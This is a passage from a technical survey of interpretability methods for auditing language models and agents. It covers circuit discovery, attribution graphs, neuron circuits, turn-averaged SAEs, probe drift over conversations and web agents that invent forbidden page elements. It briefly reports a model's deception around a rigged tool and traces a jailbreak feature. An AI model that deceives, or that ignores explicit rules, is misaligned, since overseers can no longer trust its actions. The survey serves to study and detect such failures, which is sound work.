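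ACDC also needs a separate forward pass, or run of the model, for every edge, and the number of edges grows quickly. Each head has three inputs (for its queries, its keys and the values it copies), and each input can read from every head in an earlier layer. In about half of all ordered pairs of heads, the first is in an earlier layer than the second, so a model with $N$ heads has roughly $\tfrac{3}{2}N^2$ edges between them. The counts below also include edges involving the MLP layers, the input and the output. Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

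| Model | Attention heads | Edges | Time at 0.1 seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 32,491 | 54 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1,592,881 | 44 hours |
| Chinchilla 70B | 5,120 | 39,667,961 | 46 days |

Groups of heads in Llama share their keys and values, so a stricter count of edges for that model would be about half as large. But assuming a tenth of a second per pass for every model underestimates the time for larger ones, which need far more arithmetic per pass. Treating each token position separately would also multiply the number of edges.

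Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. They run the model once on the original prompt and once on the contrasting one, and record each edge's activations, $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the sensitivity of the metric $L$ to every edge at once. The estimated effect of patching an edge is

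$$\Delta_e L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many edges there are. For Llama 3.1 8B, three passes replace 1.6 million.

This method, edge attribution patching, did better overall than ACDC when Syed and colleagues judged both against circuits that people had found by hand. But its individual estimates were poor. On a small model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching, and were typically about twice the true size. The estimates are inaccurate because the gradient only describes very small changes. For example, suppose that moving an edge a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the contrasting activation changes the metric by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$. The full move changes the metric by 1, but the slope at the start is 2, so the estimate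 is double the true effect.

The slope at any point in this example is $2 - 2\lambda$, which averages 1 over the whole move, so averaging the gradient at several points gives the right answer. Integrated gradients refines the estimate in this way, which makes the resulting circuits more faithful, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Each point requires another backward pass, but this is still a manageable amount of compute. As another compromise, Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

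So searching for circuits is now feasible in large models. But a person still has to work out what each component does, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. These methods also need contrasting prompts and a number to measure, such as a logit difference, and both are often unavailable for a chat model's answers.

### What survives a change of size or training

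Three older studies tested whether circuits found in one model help explain another. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and others studied how Chinchilla, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter. Patching worked much as it had on small models, and the researchers used it to find a small set of heads and MLP layers that produce the letter. Explaining these components was harder. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "second item", but this explained only part of what they did when the usual letters were replaced with random labels. Syed and colleagues cited this study when they wrote that manual methods had not yet produced complete circuits in larger models.

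In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and others followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities such as IOI and the kinds of heads that support them emerged together, after a similar amount of training text at each model size. One head could stop doing a job and another take it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

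Of the three, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), by Nikhil Prakash and others, comes closest to studying a chat model. They compared Llama 7B with three fine-tuned versions of it, including Vicuna, which was trained on conversations. Each prompt described which object was in which box, and the model had to name the contents of one box. All four models used mostly the same circuit to do this. Llama 7B's circuit, when run alone in the fine-tuned models, did better than the whole of Llama 7B, so fine-tuning had improved parts that already existed.

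In these studies, the algorithm and the kinds of component carried over, but the exact heads and the complete explanations did not. A circuit known from a base model is therefore a reasonable first hypothesis about its chat version, as long as researchers check where its components are in the chat model. But all three studies used tasks with one-token answers that the base models could already do to some extent. Refusing a request or choosing a tool may depend on features that only the chat model has, like those found in Gemma 2 2B, so there may be no base-model circuit to start from.

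### Building an attribution graph

Attention heads are hard to use as the units of a circuit because they are polysemantic. Circuits made of features would be easier to read, but MLP layers make them hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so one feature's effect on a later one depends on what else is active. Their solution is the transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features replace the layer's computation, so researchers can trace connections from one feature to the next.

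Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the feature strengths, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. A single cross-layer feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates in successive layers. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

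A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model on ordinary text, excluding tokens that were easy for the original model to predict. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time. That is impressive for a model built largely from readable parts, but too low to study the replacement as if it were the original.

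They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from the original model's run, and add error nodes that contain whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The replacement model's output matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

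Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, for example, that a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for naming a capital and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.6. Texas accounts for 56% of this, and 11% has no explanation, because nothing feeds into an error node.

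Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $\tilde A$, they add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes:

$$B = \tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. They then sort the remaining features into groups by hand. This takes judgement, since several features may respond to the word "digital" in slightly different contexts.

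### Checking the graph against the model

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model Anthropic was selling at the time, and tested them by intervening on the model itself. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin".

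The effects of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap should not have produced California's capital if the model relied only on the shortcut.

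An arithmetic example shows how precise the explanations are. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of features for the sum's approximate size and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

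Across many prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The graphs are therefore a good indication of which features affect one another. They predict exact effects much less well, particularly many layers after an intervention, because small differences between the two models accumulate. Agreement is also somewhat easier to obtain because the interventions hold attention fixed and Ameisen and colleagues usually reported the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect.

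### Three prompts out of four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

Frozen attention is a major reason for the failures. The graph shows what information attention moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the correct option, but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model recognised that option as correct. An attribution graph of an IOI sentence would presumably have the same gap, because the core of that circuit is a set of heads that direct the attention of other heads. Path patching, an older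 method, can explain how those heads do this in GPT-2.

Unusual inputs cause a different failure. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The graph also omits inactive features, even when they matter. For example, features for familiar names suppress the model's features for being unable to answer. If this suppression leads the model to invent an answer, the suppressed features do not appear in the graph.

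The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. This could make it hard to combine graphs from many failed runs, since the same mechanism may involve different features each time.

Replications on open models have been encouraging but limited. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features. The replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly, and the attribution graph for a greater-than prompt contained readable features for large numbers. But in the known circuit, neurons promote different years depending on the starting year. Several of the transcoder's features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and would support "62" even when the war in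 the prompt began in '90. It is unclear whether the transcoder divides up the same computation differently or has learned a different one. Open-source software can now also make attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, and Neuronpedia displays them.

Feature connections may also help with feature audits, where many features can share a label but only some affect the model's behaviour. A May 2026 update from Anthropic, again presented as preliminary, describes two features that both respond to the colour green. Both are active when the model answers a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changes the answer. The first mostly feeds into features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer to a question about the code for green.

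To find such connections, the researchers multiply the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between two features by a measure of how often they are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Without this adjustment, many of the largest weights connect features that are never active at the same time. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank groups of three to five similar features to predict which one would change an answer. They scored the right feature's place in the ranking from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With only example texts, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved it to 0.446, and adding the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. This is a modest gain on ten small groups of features, but it could help an auditor who has fifty candidate features and time to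 test five.

### Neurons as the unit

An attribution graph of this kind requires a trained transcoder, and few are available. Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. Per-layer transcoders are an alternative, but they leave more of the computation to error nodes. Several researchers now argue that the model's own neurons are good enough to make a dictionary unnecessary.

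Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. Earlier studies used as "neurons" the values of an MLP layer's output after it is projected back to the size of the residual stream. Each of those values is a mixture of the real neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to have a meaning. Using the values before the projection made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality.

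Their second change was a better way of scoring neurons, called RelP. The model runs as usual, but when computing gradients RelP treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron as constants for that prompt. The score of a neuron $v$ on a prompt $x$ with a contrasting prompt $x'$ is

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the metric, such as a logit difference. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons.

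Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", which the model should continue with "like", not "likes". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. The method also worked without contrasting prompts, with zero in place of $v(x')$. This may be the more important result for chat models, because minimal pairs are rare in real conversations.

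Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found 257 neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and steering five of the six changed the answer as expected. Across 50 similar questions, turning a single neuron up or down could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The match between two different models is striking, but Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for and chose the 23 neurons by hand.

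In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) broadened the case for neurons by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model from Alibaba. Setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role in the circuits they belonged to. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Cammarata, a co-author, estimates in the companion essay that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, by contrast, a rater could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

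Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to ignore. The comparison with random text is easy, since even the one-word description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. A 2.9% increase in average loss could also hide serious damage on a few rare tokens, which are probably the cases that matter in an audit of failures.

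In 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, compared neurons with transcoders, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison dropped neurons with low activations instead of tracing connections among all the neurons, which would have been the direct test. They compared neurons with SAEs, not with cross-layer transcoders, so neither paper ran the direct test. *Circuit Tracing* also predicts that graphs made of raw neurons would yield plenty of insights. *Do we need sparsity afterall* describes a much smaller experiment, about 20 hours of work on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, and concludes that sparse features are helpful but not strictly necessary for some limited purposes.

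Even if each neuron has one readable function, a circuit may still be hard to interpret because each function may involve many neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce over 80% of the agreement behaviour when their circuit included individual connections as well as neurons. They say that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

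Using neurons would still spare an auditor from training a dictionary, checking whether it fits the chat model and worrying about what it left out. The base and chat versions of a model also have the same neurons, so comparing them would be simple, although a neuron's role could drift as feature roles do. The tables would be bigger, however. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so a 10,000-token trajectory would produce about 4.6 billion activations, or 9 gigabytes at two bytes each. With that many neurons to test, the smallest p-value in a feature audit would have to be below about 0.0000001 to pass the Holm correction, roughly a twentieth of the limit for GPT-2 small's dictionary.

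However, switching to neurons does not explain the model's attention, because RelP also holds the attention weights constant. A neuron circuit for the sentence about John and Mary would still leave out why the model attended to "Mary".

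## From single tokens to long transcripts

The audit of GPT-2 small could average over the last three tokens of each prompt because the answer came next, and an attribution graph explains the prediction of one chosen token. In a long conversation, nobody knows beforehand which position matters, and reading every position produces more material than anyone can use.

### Too many features to read

Suppose 50 features are active on each token. A 20-token IOI prompt then gives 1,000 feature activations, which a patient person could look through. A 10,000-token transcript gives 500,000. Many would be uninteresting, because SAE features often respond to syntax or particular words. Anthropic, which uses SAEs to investigate worrying transcripts from its own models, calls such features "boring" and describes the work as unwieldy.

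An auditor could shorten the list by keeping only each feature's highest strength in the transcript, but this makes transcript length a confounder. A feature that is active at random on one token in 1,000 will be active somewhere in 63% of 1,000-token transcripts and 95% of 3,000-token ones. If failed runs tend to be longer, many irrelevant features will look like signs of failure. Averaging each feature's strength over the transcript avoids most of this problem, but it nearly hides a feature that matters at only one token. Testing each position separately doesn't help either, because the 4,000th token of one transcript doesn't correspond to the 4,000th token of another.

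### Averaging before looking for features

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations first and look for features afterwards. For a turn with a set of tokens $T$, they compute the mean residual stream and train an SAE to reconstruct it:

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar x))\rVert^2$$

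The average has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the SAE's design and code stay the same. With 50 active features per turn, the count for a 10,000-token transcript of 20 turns is back to 1,000 feature activations.

Averaging a feature's strength over a turn favors features that stay active across many tokens. In a 200-token turn, a feature with strength 1 on every token averages 1, while a feature with strength 10 on a single token averages only 0.05. The average therefore keeps information about topic, tone and persona, which tend to persist, but loses most traces of individual words.

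Der and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from a layer about 70% of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The data were 1.58 million replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, averaging about 170 tokens each. The dictionary had 32,768 features, of which about 128 were active per turn. One pass through the data took an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs.

The squared reconstruction error, as a share of the activation's squared length, was 0.097 for the SAE trained on turn averages and 0.355 for an SAE trained on single tokens and given the same averages. An auditor therefore shouldn't put averages through an existing per-token SAE, but training a new one on averages takes little compute.

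One example shows the method's appeal for studying failures. A user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", whereas the per-token SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, not errors. But Der and colleagues picked this example for its clear contrast, and the feature might respond to the type of puzzle rather than the error if most replies to such puzzles in the dataset were wrong. Running the same exchange with the answer 88 would be a simple way to check.

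The researchers also compared the SAEs on 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In a test of discrimination, the judge read the labels of one turn's features and tried to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, whose labels often mention specific words. Turn-averaged features did better in a test of coverage, where the judge was given a summary of the turn with 24 entries, such as topic, tone and certainty, and chose the set of features that described it more completely. Anthropic's summary of the research says the judge preferred turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The full paper reports 80% against the best per-token list.

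The coverage result depends a lot on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the opening of Sonnet's reply, a common way to control its format, Sonnet's average preference for turn-averaged features fell from 83% to 49%, no better than chance. A smaller Claude model favoured them with or without this change. A numerical comparison of the labels with the summaries also scored turn-averaged features slightly higher (0.663 against 0.647 for the better per-token list).

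Der and colleagues also did something close to a feature audit. They had the model answer questions under opposing instructions, then ranked features by the ratio of their average strengths in the two groups of answers. For a malicious persona, both SAEs gave sensible results, including features for insults and harmful instructions. The results were stranger when they told the model to invent facts in one group and state only what was certain in the other. The turn-averaged feature most associated with invention was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", almost the opposite of the instruction. Perhaps the feature responds to questions about the future however the model answers them. This result suggests that labels for whole turns need as much checking as labels for tokens.

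### What the average leaves out

Averaging over tokens reduces the influence of uninteresting words, but it can also hide a decision. An agent might commit to the wrong tool at the token where it writes the tool's name, and in a 200-token turn that token makes up half a percent of the average. In the case of Claude Opus 4.6 and the rigged tool, the explanations mentioned deception at only one token, which an average over the whole reply could easily have hidden.

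Models also store information unevenly across tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, and that information about a multi-token name gathers at its last token. They leave open how this affects averaging, which weights every token equally.

Averaging dilutes a brief activation more as the text gets longer. In a document of 27,000 tokens, a feature with strength 10 at a single token adds less than 0.0004 to the average. The turn-averaged SAE still found sensible topics in two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, selected from around 50, even though they were over 150 times as long as an average training turn. For an audit, it would make more sense to use averaged features to find the turns where failed runs differ from successful ones, then read those turns token by token.

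### Two scales in one dictionary

To avoid having to choose, Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE. Its first $h$ features must reconstruct the turn average, and the whole dictionary must reconstruct each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t)) - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \mathrm{dec}_h(\mathrm{enc}(\bar x)_{1:h}) - \bar x \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}_h$ uses only the first $h$ feature directions, and $\alpha$ weights the second goal. They used $\alpha = 1$ and gave half the dictionary to each kind of feature. They also tried a decoupled version, with one SAE for the average $\bar x$ and another for each token's difference from it, $x_t - \bar x$.

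| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested SAE is nearly as accurate as each specialist at its own task. An error above 1 is worse than always guessing zero. The decoupled version is less accurate. More fundamentally, researchers cannot use it to trace any effect of turn-level features on token-level ones, because changing a turn-level feature shifts every token in the turn by the same amount and leaves $x_t - \bar x$ unchanged.

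Although the nested SAE reconstructed well, it did not describe turns well. The better of its feature lists won only 31.5% of the coverage comparisons. About 99% of the features on its lists came from the turn-level half, so it was in effect a turn-averaged SAE with half as many features.

### Attribution graphs for conversations

Averaging also makes attribution graphs much smaller. With 128 active features per token at each of four layers, a 10,000-token transcript has 5.1 million possible nodes. With 128 per turn instead, a transcript of 20 turns has 10,240. Der and colleagues compute the weight of the edge from feature $A$ to a feature $B$ in a later layer as

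$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} a_{A,t}\,\big(d_A \cdot g_t\big)$$

where $T_A$ is the source turn, $a_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, and $d_A$ is its direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how sensitive $B$'s average input is to a small change in the residual stream at $t$. The sum therefore estimates $A$'s effect at each token, and dividing by $|T_A|$ stops long turns from dominating. For a turn-averaged feature, $a_{A,t}$ is the same at every token.

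One test used a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with 12 paragraphs on different subjects. Eight questions were each meant to draw on one paragraph, and each raised that paragraph's share of the attribution compared with a neutral request. The increases were small. A multiplication problem raised the mathematics paragraph's share from 6.2% to 7.0%, while the paragraph on the model's identity already had 20.2% under the neutral request. Raw shares would therefore be a poor guide to which instruction mattered. Per-token graphs gave almost the same results, so grouping tokens made the graphs smaller but no more accurate in this test.

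Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, from which they assembled a smaller graph by hand. In the smaller graph, features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns feed into a feature for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to override safety rules), which feeds into one for repetitive text. Tracing with per-token features instead led to chemical names and JSON, a data format. The jailbreak explanation is more plausible, but it is based on one hand-built case. A direct test would be to suppress the jailbreak feature and see whether the repetition stops.

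They did test individual edges on a larger scale. In 300 conversations of two to six turns, they took the 40 strongest edges in each graph, pushed along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, and measured the change in the target feature's input. They did this for three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The direction of the change matched the edge's sign almost every time. The size of the change also correlated with the size of the edge, though less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and less well in longer conversations. The nested SAE's features left the least computation to error nodes, which may make it the better choice for graphs despite its weak descriptions. These tests measure effects on other features rather than on what the model writes, and six turns is short for an agent.

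### Separating slow information from fast

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep one set of features per token but train a fifth of the dictionary to change slowly. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the strengths of these high-level features at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ texts, the extra loss is

$$-\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

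plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles swapped. It is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those of tokens in other texts. Without this contrast, training could satisfy the loss by making the features constant everywhere.

In Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features had jumps about a third smaller than the corresponding features of an ordinary SAE, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues then compared preferred and rejected answers in a dataset of human safety ratings. Rejected answers had stronger features for formal language and quotations, which seemed irrelevant. But by following up on these features, the researchers found that rejected answers were longer, because raters often had to choose between a detailed harmful answer and a short useless one, and picked the useless one. An audit of failures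 needs to expose such confounders.

A temporal SAE produces long stretches of the same feature, which are easier to read than scattered activations, but it does not reduce the number of activations. Der and colleagues object that features for broad concepts often activate at scattered positions, so rewarding similarity between neighbouring tokens may be a mistake.

Another option is to change what the SAE predicts. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained one SAE to reconstruct a passage's own average and another to predict the average of the neighbouring passage, a task that should favour shared subject matter over wording. High-level concepts accounted for 34.8% of the first SAE's features, against 17.2% for a per-token SAE. The second SAE was best at matching passages from the same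 document that shared few words.

Ma and colleagues had found that supposed reasoning features often respond to words like "wait". The first SAE also did well on this problem. Its backtracking feature detected 66% of passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, but with the telltale words removed. The per-token and temporal SAEs detected under 5%. This is encouraging for audits, but *Beyond Token Scale* used a base model and ordinary text, and ran each passage separately, whereas a turn in a conversation depends on what came before. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes each reasoning step together with the steps before it, so that the features can mainly represent what the new step adds.

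Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make a more general criticism. The usual SAE loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the next. In real models, they found, up to 80% of the variance in an activation is predictable from the previous 500 tokens. They therefore split each activation into two parts:

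$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions. An attention layer computes the predictable part $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE finds a sparse code $z_{n,t}$ for what those tokens don't predict.

In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. Lubana and colleagues also trained the method on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and applied it to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations with the chat version. The predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time, while ordinary SAE features changed abruptly. However, the predictable part is not sparse, so an auditor can get a short list of features with readable labels for the new part but not for the slow-moving state of the conversation.

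### When a direction changes sides

All of these methods use one fixed set of directions for a whole conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning. They gave the chat version of Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to score true answers above false ones. If $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the false one, their measure was

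$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

A negative margin means that the probe has the answers the wrong way round.

A first probe failed once the user announced an opposite day and the conversation included two deliberately wrong answers. It may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give instead of which was true, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training data. The new probe still failed in longer conversations, including one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model promoted chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's own subject. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin switched between positive and negative as the speaker changed.

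Most of these conversations were scripts the model had not written, but a conversation it took part in gave similar results. Science fiction stories had much less effect, and the 4B version of Gemma 3 hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role. Its answers also changed, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%. Perhaps the direction always stood for "what this character would say", and the label "true" was wrong. Either way, someone who labelled the direction at the first turn and kept that label would misread later turns.

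Steering can fail in the same way. A direction that pushed the model towards "Yes" at the start pushed it towards "No" after the chakra conversation, though it worked normally after the one about consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues used few conversations, some of them extreme, and did not test SAE features. But they warn that SAE labels also depend on a feature's meaning staying constant.

Probes can also fail on more ordinary conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) trained probes on single prompts to detect when a question lacked necessary information, then applied them to 423 conversations in which a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55, often worse than guessing. In most conversations, the probes indicated one or two turns too early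 that the model had enough information. The direction that separated complete from incomplete requests in conversations was 57 to 81 degrees away from any direction derived from the single prompts.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUC of about 0.93. However, a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91, and predicting from only the fraction of the conversation completed gave 0.93. An audit of transcripts should include both as baselines.

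Drift in a probe is also easy to miss. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, an auditor who paused halfway through a conversation to try standard science questions would have found the probe working well, even though it was already wrong about the subject under discussion. The test questions therefore have to concern that subject, and feature labels need examples from late turns as well as early ones.

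## What the methods have shown about agents' decisions

A long agent run has all the difficulties of a long conversation, plus others that arise because the agent's actions change what it sees next. Few studies have looked inside a model while it works through a task. One of them tried probes, patching, steering and SAE features on the same failure, with mixed results. Most of the others isolate a single decision, usually whether to call a tool, and report more success.

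### Page elements that do not exist

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied web agents that try to use page elements that do not exist. Their agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites, using tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then an action from the list. In one case, it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the used-car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that was not on the list instead of clicking the available "Shop" link.

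The agent took 2,071 actions across 300 episodes of at most ten steps each. Of these actions, 32.6% named an element that was not on the list, although the prompt forbade this in capital letters. The invented elements often had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The model seems to have followed a strategy that works on most websites, regardless of whether this page allowed it.

A simple program can detect this failure without interpretability by comparing the action with the list. This makes the failure a good test case, because every step has an exact label, not just the whole run.

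Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict invented actions from the residual stream. No episode had steps in both the training and test data. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80 on 356 test actions. The researchers conclude that the model can commit to a bad action several tokens before it appears. This would violate what they call temporal locality, the assumption that a decision is represented when it appears in the output.

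Alternatively, the probe may be detecting prompts that make failure more likely. For example, the prompt includes a verdict on each earlier step it shows, so the probe could partly be predicting failure from past failures. Aghzal and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the text. They also trained probes at the point where the model starts to specify the page element, and even the layer 0 probe did well there. By then the model has written its thought and the type of action, and a classifier trained on those words might do just as well.

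### Steering towards valid actions

To test whether the probe's direction affects behaviour, the researchers turned its weights $w$ into a steering vector:

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert}$$

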